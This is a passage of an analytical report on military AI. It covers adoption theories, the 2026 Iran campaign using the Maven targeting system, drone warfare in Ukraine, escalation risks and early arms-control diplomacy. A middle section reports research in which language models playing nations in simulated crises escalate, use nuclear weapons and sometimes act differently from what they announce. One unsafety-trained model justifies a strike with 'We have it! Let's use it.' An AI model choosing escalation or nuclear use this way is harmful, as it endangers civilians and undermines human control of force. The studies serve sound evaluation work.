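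Scharre (2026) argues that the United States held long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons but won't hold one in drones and AI, because both are becoming cheap enough for smaller states. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British forces already use AI in targeting. Scharre's argument is stronger for drones than for AI. A basic attack drone needs no AI, and a state that can afford thousands of them may still be unable to build anything like Maven, the US military's AI targeting system.

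An early adopter can also get stuck with its first choices. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it couldn't quickly replace Claude in Maven because it had relied on a single supplier. A military that started two years later could have chosen among several.

Early systems tend to have more faults, and using them shows the enemy what to prepare for. Britain had both problems when it introduced the tank in 1916.

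### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how quickly a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on its financial cost and the organisational difficulty of adopting it. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational difficulty depends on how far the innovation changes what a force regards as its main task and whether it threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz defines an innovation as a change in how a military fights, so buying a new machine does not count by itself.

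Combining the two costs gives four cases.

| Financial cost | Organisational change | Who should gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Small | Nearly everyone, so early adopters soon lose their lead |
| High | Small | Rich states, including those already ahead |
| Low | Large | States with adaptable armed forces, even if they are poorer |
| High | Large | The few states that can manage both, for a long time |

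Prussia is an example of the third case. In the mid-19th century, all the countries of Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly, and it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Prussia's advantage ended when other armies reorganised in the same way.

Some military uses of AI are harder to adopt than others. Horowitz thought AI would be easy to adopt for Project Maven's original task, sorting drone video, because it threatened nobody's career. He expected more resistance to swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft. The US military had already declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, which Horowitz attributed to bureaucratic resistance.

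Horowitz's theory is harder to apply in advance, because it is difficult to know whether an organisation can absorb a technology until it has tried. He acknowledges this problem with arguments from military culture, but it also applies to his own theory.

### A naval case: aircraft carriers

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but gained little from being first. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleship guns. For most of the interwar period, the Royal Air Force also controlled the aircraft on British ships, so the navy had limited say over the planes it would fight with.

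The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Japan used six carriers together to strike Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Carrier warfare was hard to copy even after it had been shown to work. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China was only starting to become competent at it after 20 years of work.

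The case fits adoption-capacity theory very well, but Horowitz developed the theory partly from carriers, so it isn't an independent test. The case also leaves out how Japan lost its lead. Japan lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and could not replace its ships and trained pilots fast enough. The United States commissioned 17 large Essex-class carriers before the war ended. Good organisation brought Japan about six months of victories, but after that it couldn't make up for America's greater industrial capacity.

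### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding gives industry the larger role. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their largest gains only when other technologies and working methods change around them. Ding argues that the countries that adopt them most widely pull ahead economically, even if others invented them. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, which then grew faster.

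Ding repeated the argument in an interview for Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because more American institutions train AI engineers to a decent standard. He therefore advises Washington to train more of them and "run fast" instead of restricting China's access to technology.

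*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea to armed forces using the history of electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet carried radios by 1900, and the Russian and Japanese navies used them in war in 1904. Germany did not fit its whole air force with full radio equipment until 1938. Military use therefore began about 12 years after Hertz's demonstration and took about 50 years to become widespread.

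Even experts misjudged which military uses of electricity would matter. Bradley Fiske, an American admiral who invented more than 130 devices and promoted electricity in the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Others expected electric death rays. Instead, the gains came from many unglamorous improvements, such as searchlights, telephones and electrically fired guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

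Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military can make full use of such a technology only if it can draw on a strong civilian industry. Their example is Russia, whose navy jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. The Russian military paid for research and trained scientists, but the country had no leading electrical companies and imported important parts. In 1914 one of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Russians also failed to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 men.

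To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few uses outside war. Russia's gap with Britain was much smaller in submarines, and its best boats matched foreign ones. The comparison is sensible but imperfect, because Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg had other causes, including poor cooperation between its commanders.

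If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that new technologies may now spread faster. The use of Maven against Iran is consistent with their argument, because electricity also had dramatic early uses. French troops used electric searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870, decades before electricity transformed warfare.

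*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews of Ding's book that includes several objections. Daniel Drezner argues that Ding identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, which makes the theory a poor guide to choosing among new ones. He adds that politicians have little reason to act on a theory about changes that take decades. The same is true of a defence ministry preparing for a war in 2027. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold a country back. This question matters for South Korea, where civilians have taken up AI quickly but largely through American products.

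Horowitz and Ding seem to disagree about whether AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Horowitz thought it might, if commercial companies kept leading its development. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying one electric generator does not electrify an army. They disagree partly about what counts as adoption. A Chinese unit can download DeepSeek in an afternoon, which fits Horowitz's point about access, but the unit may take years to change how it works, which fits Ding's.

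### A land case: tanks

Britain first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. Of the 49 tanks in the area, about a third broke down or got stuck before reaching the starting line. The attack gained only a little ground and revealed the new weapon to the Germans, who soon had more armour-piercing bullets and were digging wider trenches. Britain learned from the failure, and in November 1917 it used more than 400 tanks together at Cambrai with much more success.

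Britain and France did not stay ahead in tank warfare despite their early experience. Britain set up an experimental mechanised force in 1927 and disbanded it after two summers. France kept large numbers of its 1918 tanks and assigned many of its newer ones to support infantry at walking pace. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from owning tanks, so the German army had few old machines or habits to protect when it rearmed in the 1930s.

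In May 1940 France had more tanks than the invading Germans, and many of them had thicker armour and bigger guns. The Germans put theirs into ten divisions that also had motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. Nearly all their tanks had radios, while most French tanks did not. German troops reached the Channel coast ten days after the attack began. Organisation explains only part of the German success, because the French had also sent their best mobile forces into the Low Countries, away from the main German thrust.

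The result favours Horowitz's theory over Ding's. Radio was part of a general-purpose technology that improved tanks, aircraft and artillery, as Ding and Dafoe would expect, but France also had a substantial electrical industry. The two armies differed mostly in how they used similar equipment. Ding's theory explains the rest of the war better. By 1943 the Soviet Union and the United States had learned to fight the same way and were building far more tanks than Germany.

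Both cases suggest that organisation matters most at the start of a war and industrial depth matters more as it goes on. This matters for Taiwan because nobody knows whether a war there would last weeks or years.

### What wide use is worth

A less effective tool can add more to an army's output if more units use it. Suppose an army has 100 units that all produce the same amount. A tool that raises output by 40 per cent in ten units adds 0.10 × 40 = 4 per cent to the army's total. A tool that raises output by only 25 per cent, but in 50 units, adds 0.50 × 25 = 12.5 per cent. The better tool would have to reach about 31 units to match that.

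In a version of the example that includes timing, Army A starts with the better tool in ten units and adds five more each year. Army B starts two years later with the weaker tool but adds 20 units a year.

| Years since A started | Gain for A | Gain for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 10% |
| 6 | 16% | 20% |

Army A, which starts early, stays ahead of Army B for a little over four and a half years. Starting early was the right choice if war breaks out in the third year, but B is better off if it breaks out in the eighth. A government that expects war soon therefore has a better case for adopting a narrow system quickly than one preparing for a long rivalry.

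The calculation assumes that every unit's output counts equally and that nothing else limits total output. If a targeting team finds ten times as many targets but its army has missiles for only twice as many, the army's total output rises by much less than tenfold.

### What the Iran campaign shows

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US officials said it struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and nobody has seriously disputed that count. The evidence for the Maven system's role is weaker. India TV (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to identify and strike nearly 1,000 targets and launched about 900 missiles in the first 12 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.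 These accounts don't establish how many of the targets Maven itself found.

CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is very unlikely to be true of strikes, because Cooper called the early campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American staff planned without Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS also quotes an anonymous official who says that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster, so the tenfold figure may have originally referred to staff work.

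The pace of strikes gives a better idea of what limited the campaign. The daily rates in the first, second and fourth rows below are calculated from the official totals, and the third is a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor reports.

| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Next few days, to about 5 March | About 1,000 more | Roughly 200 to 350 |
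| After three weeks | Not given | 300 to 500 |
| First 38 days together | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The pace dropped by two thirds or more after the first day, even though Maven was just as fast on the second, which suggests that staff work was not the main limit. The first day probably used a target list prepared in advance, with ships and aircraft already in position. After that, the supply of weapons, aircraft and worthwhile targets probably mattered more than staff work. Maven most plausibly contributed later in the campaign, when staff had to find several hundred new targets a day for weeks.

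Nobody outside the US military can say what share of the strikes depended on AI, and officials may not know either. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not be recording whether it used AI in individual strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance. Newswav also cites a finding by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit more targets in Iran in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months against Islamic State. This shows how intense the bombing was, but Islamic State had no air defences or navy to bomb, and the coalition's campaign started slowly.

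The worst known error came on the first day. A US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to Klare. The building had once been part of a military base, and Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare writes that the site had also entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely to blame than new technology. As of May 2026, these findings were still preliminary.

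Human error and AI error are hard to separate here. In 1999, long before Maven, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the American government blamed outdated maps. AI changes how many such records staff have to check in a day. An inquiry would be most useful if it established how long somebody looked at the Minab site before approving the strike, and whether they had a recent picture of it.

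It is also hard to judge what the campaign achieved. The White House listed more than 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, together about 38 per cent of the 13,000. These figures count the targets US forces hit, but don't show how many missiles Iran could still launch afterwards or whether the strikes changed its government's decisions. The strikes reportedly killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound on the first day, but a head of state's compound can be found without image recognition.

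American officers say Maven's speed kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost, which is plausible, but they use the system themselves. Scharre's lesson from the war is that cheap drones and AI now let weaker states threaten American forces well behind the front. Both could be right, because fast targeting helps an attacker destroy what it can find, but cheap drones are easy to hide and replace.

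### What Ukraine shows

Russia and Ukraine are rapidly fielding drones and interceptors with some autonomy, as Shinde notes in his Lowy Institute article. The most common form of autonomy is guidance over the last stretch of flight, which protects a piloted drone against jamming.

In the best-known estimate, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that AI guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures are not from a controlled trial, and developers and officials have an interest in reporting high figures. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, two British researchers, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 20–40 per cent already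 succeed without AI guidance, it would improve the hit rate roughly two to four times, rather than the four to eight times implied by Bondar's figures.

Whether an early advantage is worth paying for depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and hits 30 per cent of the time, so that each hit costs about $1,670. If AI guidance doubles the price to $1,000 and raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs about $1,330. If the enemy then finds a partial countermeasure and the rate falls to 50 per cent, each hit costs $2,000, more than with the plain drone. In this example, AI guidance lowers the cost per hit only while the hit rate stays above 60 per cent.

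Countermeasures in Ukraine can make a weapon ineffective within weeks. One example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that is guided by satellite signals and does not use AI. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US research institute, told Congress that about 70 per cent of the shells were effective when Ukraine first fired them, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, because Russian forces had learned to jam the signals. An army that had bought a ten-year stock would have found most of its shells ineffective within two months.

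Drones that steer by camera avoid jamming, but troops have responded with nets, smoke, decoys and short-range guns. In 2024 Russia began getting around jamming another way, with drones that trail a thin optical cable, and Ukraine was fielding its own within about a year. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so the drone needs neither a radio nor AI. Both sides have had leads in Ukraine, but neither has kept one for long.

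### Which uses reward an early start

Early adoption of office AI is sensible but gives little military advantage. The tools are cheap, need little reorganisation and come from companies that sell to almost anyone. Adoption-capacity theory predicts no lasting lead from such technology. The Pentagon has published little evidence of what people get done with GenAI.mil. On Ding's argument, two million staff who are used to AI may adopt other uses faster. That could be the main benefit, if they also learn to notice mistakes.

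A lead seems most likely to last in targeting, because commercial models are only a small part of a system like Maven. The rest is connections to hundreds of data sources, agreed procedures and staff who have practised with it, which a rival cannot download. So far, the public evidence concerns speed and staff numbers, with hardly any on accuracy. The Minab strike shows the harm a bad data record can do when an army hits 1,000 targets in a day. An early start is worth most if the army uses the extra time to keep its data current and check the software's proposals, and it could be harmful if the army uses the time only to strike more.

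For autonomous weapons, learning early is valuable but buying a large stock early is risky. Ukraine's experience suggests that a design may work for only weeks or months before the enemy adapts. South Korea would probably get more from buying its planned expendable drones in small, frequent batches, from factories that can change the design, than from a single large order. Hegseth's view that the side that updates fastest wins is more convincing for drones than for most other weapons. It is a reason to practise updating drones in peacetime, but not to skip the tests that show whether an update works.

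## How military AI could make war or escalation more likely

Military AI could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a large one, even if no government wants that. Leaders might have less time to decide, software might make errors that a rival misreads, and officers might trust machines too much. Nuclear states might fear that AI will find their hidden weapons, and rivals might not know how strong the other side is. Each of these dangers depends on conditions that may not hold.

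NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from an unintended event, from inadvertent escalation, which follows from a deliberate act that alarms a rival more than expected. A weapon firing at the wrong ship is an accident. A state that moves its missiles out of their shelters to protect them may escalate inadvertently if its rival thinks it is about to launch.

### Less time to decide

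Faster targeting, such as hitting a missile truck after 16 minutes instead of 40, makes war more likely only if the defender would lose something essential by waiting and therefore plans to fire first or lets machines decide. A state whose forces can survive a first strike can wait without that loss.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at the RAND Corporation in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems. Players switched their weapons to more autonomous settings to signal resolve, and the speed of those weapons then led to unplanned escalation. This was a single exploratory game about conventional war, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often.

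CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged, then largely recovered, within about half an hour. No authority can halt two rival armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading. A flash war could start only if both sides had weapons near each other that were allowed to fire without human approval. It would stop when those weapons ran out of targets or ammunition, unless people chose to send more.

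Faster software can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting it takes 3 minutes, confirming the warning takes 10 and passing on an order takes 5, which leaves 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts confirmation to 4 minutes, leaders have 18 minutes. They gain from this only if the warning is right and they use the extra time to think.

### Errors and misread signals

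On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. AI might be better at telling sunlight from a launch, but its developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

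How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm is about 1 per cent likely to be real. If the chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. Now suppose leaders believe the chance is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000. They will be 91 per cent sure of an alarm that is only 9 per cent likely to be real. A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack, have no separate way to check and think they can't wait.

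Machines also make it harder to send signals. The Lowy Institute article describes Michael Horowitz's alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American blockade ships fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow believed this, the decision to start a war would be Moscow's alone. But Moscow might think Washington was bluffing, and the ships might fire by mistake. In the real crisis, President Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through after it had identified itself. Automatic ships could have made the same exception only if someone had thought of it in advance. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

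### Trusting the machine too much

Experts brought together by RAND worried that commanders could launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). For this to happen, the bad advice would have to favour force, staff would have to accept it unchecked, and no superior could stop the strike. This could happen even if a government kept its promise that people decide on nuclear launches.

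People can make mistakes both by accepting a computer's errors and by misreporting its correct data. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after their system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

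Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with a computer's advice. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and greater knowledge reduced this overreliance. If soldiers behave similarly, brief experience with office chatbots could make some of them worse at judging when to trust a targeting program.

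### Language models in simulated crises

Several teams have tested what language models choose in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, with one model playing all eight in each simulation. Over 14 turns, each nation chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The team ran five models, which are now old, ten times each in three scenarios, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

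No model significantly calmed the situation over a game, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. (The paper calls this a rise of 256 per cent, but it is 156 per cent.) GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. One of that version's explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." The nations' assigned goals sometimes conflicted, which may have encouraged hostility. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models.

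To judge whether models are unusually aggressive, researchers need to compare them with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compares 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each team advised a US president in a fictional 2026 crisis near Taiwan, in which an AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

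In the first move the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. After a restrained first move, human teams became aggressive in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The gap between the human teams and GPT-4 could be due to chance. Describing every simulated player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness if a government wants to use a model to predict how a particular foreign leader would act.

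Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

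The rules explain part of this. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so holding back against an aggressive rival usually meant losing. Casualties did not affect who won. In three cases a model reached all-out nuclear war, but two of those resulted from a rule that randomly made some actions more escalatory to represent accidents. The opponent could not tell that these actions were accidental.

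In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, often by escalating suddenly. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. Still, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was cautious.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 expert-written scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than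 2 per cent of answers.

This figure is closer to Payne's 95 per cent than it looks, because his is a share of games and Jensen and colleagues' is a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides combined. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, the pressure of repeated play and the different models.

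Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation questions. For 24 per cent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so for 42 per cent. An officer who asked a question only once would not see this inconsistency. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out options such as private talks.

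*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. The study counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so it is better evidence that prompt wording affects how much these models escalate than that they would start a war.

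### Why a game does not predict a government

A government makes decisions through ministers, generals, lawyers and allies, who can object, resign or leak the plan. These people and their families may die if they are wrong, a risk a model does not face. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, even the simulated team discussions consisted of short statements with little disagreement.

The results also depend on the designer's choices, and nobody can check them against reality because no two great powers have fought a nuclear war. A ministry would give a model its own instructions and data, which could make it more cautious or more aggressive. The experiments are therefore more useful as product tests than as predictions of what governments would do. They can show that a tool's advice changes from one day to the next, which is a good reason to keep it out of a crisis room, whatever a government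 would do without it.

### Fear of losing hidden nuclear forces

Some nuclear states hide missiles on trucks or submarines so that enough survive a first strike to retaliate. RAND experts cited by Defense One say better sensors and faster analysis could convince these states that their forces are no longer safe. A state that believed this might build more warheads, let junior officers launch, or fire as soon as it received a warning.

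An attacker would have to find almost all the weapons at once and destroy them before they moved. The table is based on 50 launchers and an equal, independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Even a 95 per cent chance of success against each launcher would usually leave one that could destroy a city, so an attacker would need extraordinary confidence in its software. That calculation could be wrong if the chances are linked, since a single flaw might make the software miss every launcher of the same type, or breaking one of the defender's codes might expose them all. AI can also help the defender. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes RAND's idea of "fog of war machines",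 which would coordinate swarms of decoys to hide real forces.

A state that can't inspect its rival's software may assume that it works, and act early because of a capability that doesn't exist. The risk is greatest when the state has few launchers, poor warning systems and a rival that openly plans to strike first. North Korea fits that description much better than China does.

### Doubt about the rival's strength

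Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two states that agreed on who would win could usually find a bargain that both preferred to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fail to reach such a bargain because each has private information about its own strength and reason to exaggerate it.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think State A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both. If A thinks its AI has raised its chance to 65 per cent, it will demand at least 55. If B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, it will concede at most 50, so no peaceful split satisfies both. In this example, bargaining fails once A's estimate of its chance is more than 20 points above B's estimate of it, because 20 is the combined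 cost of the war.

Military AI could widen the differences in how rivals judge their relative strength, because software is hard to count and a state that demonstrates how its software works helps its rival counter it. But secrecy leads to war only if both sides are optimistic about winning. If American and Chinese planners each overestimate the other, as cautious planners tend to do, they will spend more on weapons but be less willing to use them.

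### How AI could calm a crisis

Better surveillance could prevent some wars by making surprise attacks harder and false alarms rarer. Choi suggests using AI to monitor the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. This could check whether both sides were keeping an agreement without sending inspectors. It would work best if both governments trusted the data. If only Seoul had the images, Pyongyang might suspect that the cameras were being used to choose targets.

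A government can also avoid escalating more easily after losing a machine than after losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then cancelled them, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in wargames retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

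The weakness of this argument is that governments may take more risks when they stand to lose machines instead of people. A government might send drones where it would not send pilots, and its rival might shoot at them more readily, so there could be more incidents even if each one were less dangerous. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An ally can reasonably doubt that the United States would go to war over the loss of an uncrewed ship.

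### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, which would deter any state from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

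The sabotage would begin with spying and could progress to cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, then to physical attacks on power plants or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to clarify which projects would provoke sabotage, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

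Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because governments can't reliably see how close a rival is. A missile launch is obvious, but an important AI advance may be a few lines of code. Sabotage may also fail, or only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were also sceptical of the analogy, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this plan requires a state to attack first, in peacetime.

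Suppose a state is deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival is about to gain dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds and *C* the loss from the conflict that sabotage would start. Sabotage looks worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the state would attack once its estimate of *p* rose above 22 per cent, so it could attack a project that was years from success.

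Defenders can answer that Cold War deterrence also worked despite unclear limits and poor information, and that a government must plan for a rival's bid somehow. The argument does show why a state might hesitate to concentrate its best AI work in one visible site. But it seems weak as a plan for stability, because it depends on each state judging the other's research accurately, and a mistake would mean an attack on another country's soil.

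### A crisis on the Korean Peninsula

The same fear of waiting too long could arise sooner in Korea, over weapons that already exist. Choi describes three dangers that could reinforce one another: the speed of South Korea's targeting, North Korea's fear for its nuclear arsenal, and the reliance of command and weapons on shared networks.

After a deadly clash at sea, North Korea might drive its missile trucks out of their tunnels so that one strike couldn't destroy them all. South Korean software could detect the movement within minutes and warn that a launch may be near. Commanders would then have to decide whether the trucks were dispersing or preparing to fire, which look much the same from above.

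If North Korean generals believe that the South can hit a launcher truck before it gets back under cover, they must fire soon from any truck in the open or risk losing it. Their belief matters more than the real performance of the South's targeting software, which they can't test.

To gain time, they attack a communications hub that carries South Korea's surveillance pictures, intending only to blind the drones. But the hub also carries missile-defence data and orders, so the screens in Seoul go dark in several places at once. Choi warns that South Korea or the United States could read this as the start of a larger attack on their command system.

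The South Koreans still have the trucks' last known positions, but these are quickly becoming useless. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the area is four times as large. The officers who want to strike can therefore argue that waiting means losing the targets. If a strike hits North Korea's command posts, it may trigger the automatic nuclear strike that a 2022 North Korean law calls for when an attack endangers the country's command system.

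This could lead to escalation only if South Korea had no second route for its data, American satellites left commanders unsure of what was happening, and North Korea believed it could not survive by waiting. North Korea feared a strike on its leaders long before South Korea used AI, so AI would shorten an existing crisis rather than create a new one. AI models might not help the South judge the North's intentions. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was the country deciding, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. Nobody knows whether that reflects how Pyongyang would act or only what people have written about it.

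If missile defence and surveillance ran on separate networks, Seoul could lose one without fearing that it had lost both, and more interceptors would make it less dangerous to wait. Choi also recommends shared American and South Korean rules for using AI in the combined command, and a way for Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang to talk during a crisis. North Korea stopped answering the South's routine hotline calls in April 2023.

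## What governments have agreed to restrain

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Governments have signed political declarations, which no court can enforce, and passed resolutions in the UN General Assembly, which are only recommendations. The ordinary laws of war still apply to weapons that use AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether AI needs extra rules and whether those should be binding. The United States has opposed most UN texts on the subject since 2025, South Korea has supported nearly all the voluntary ones, and China speaks in favour of rules but has signed few.

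### The summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States, China and South Korea, signed a "call to action" there, promising in general terms to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. No later REAIM text has been signed by both the United States and China.

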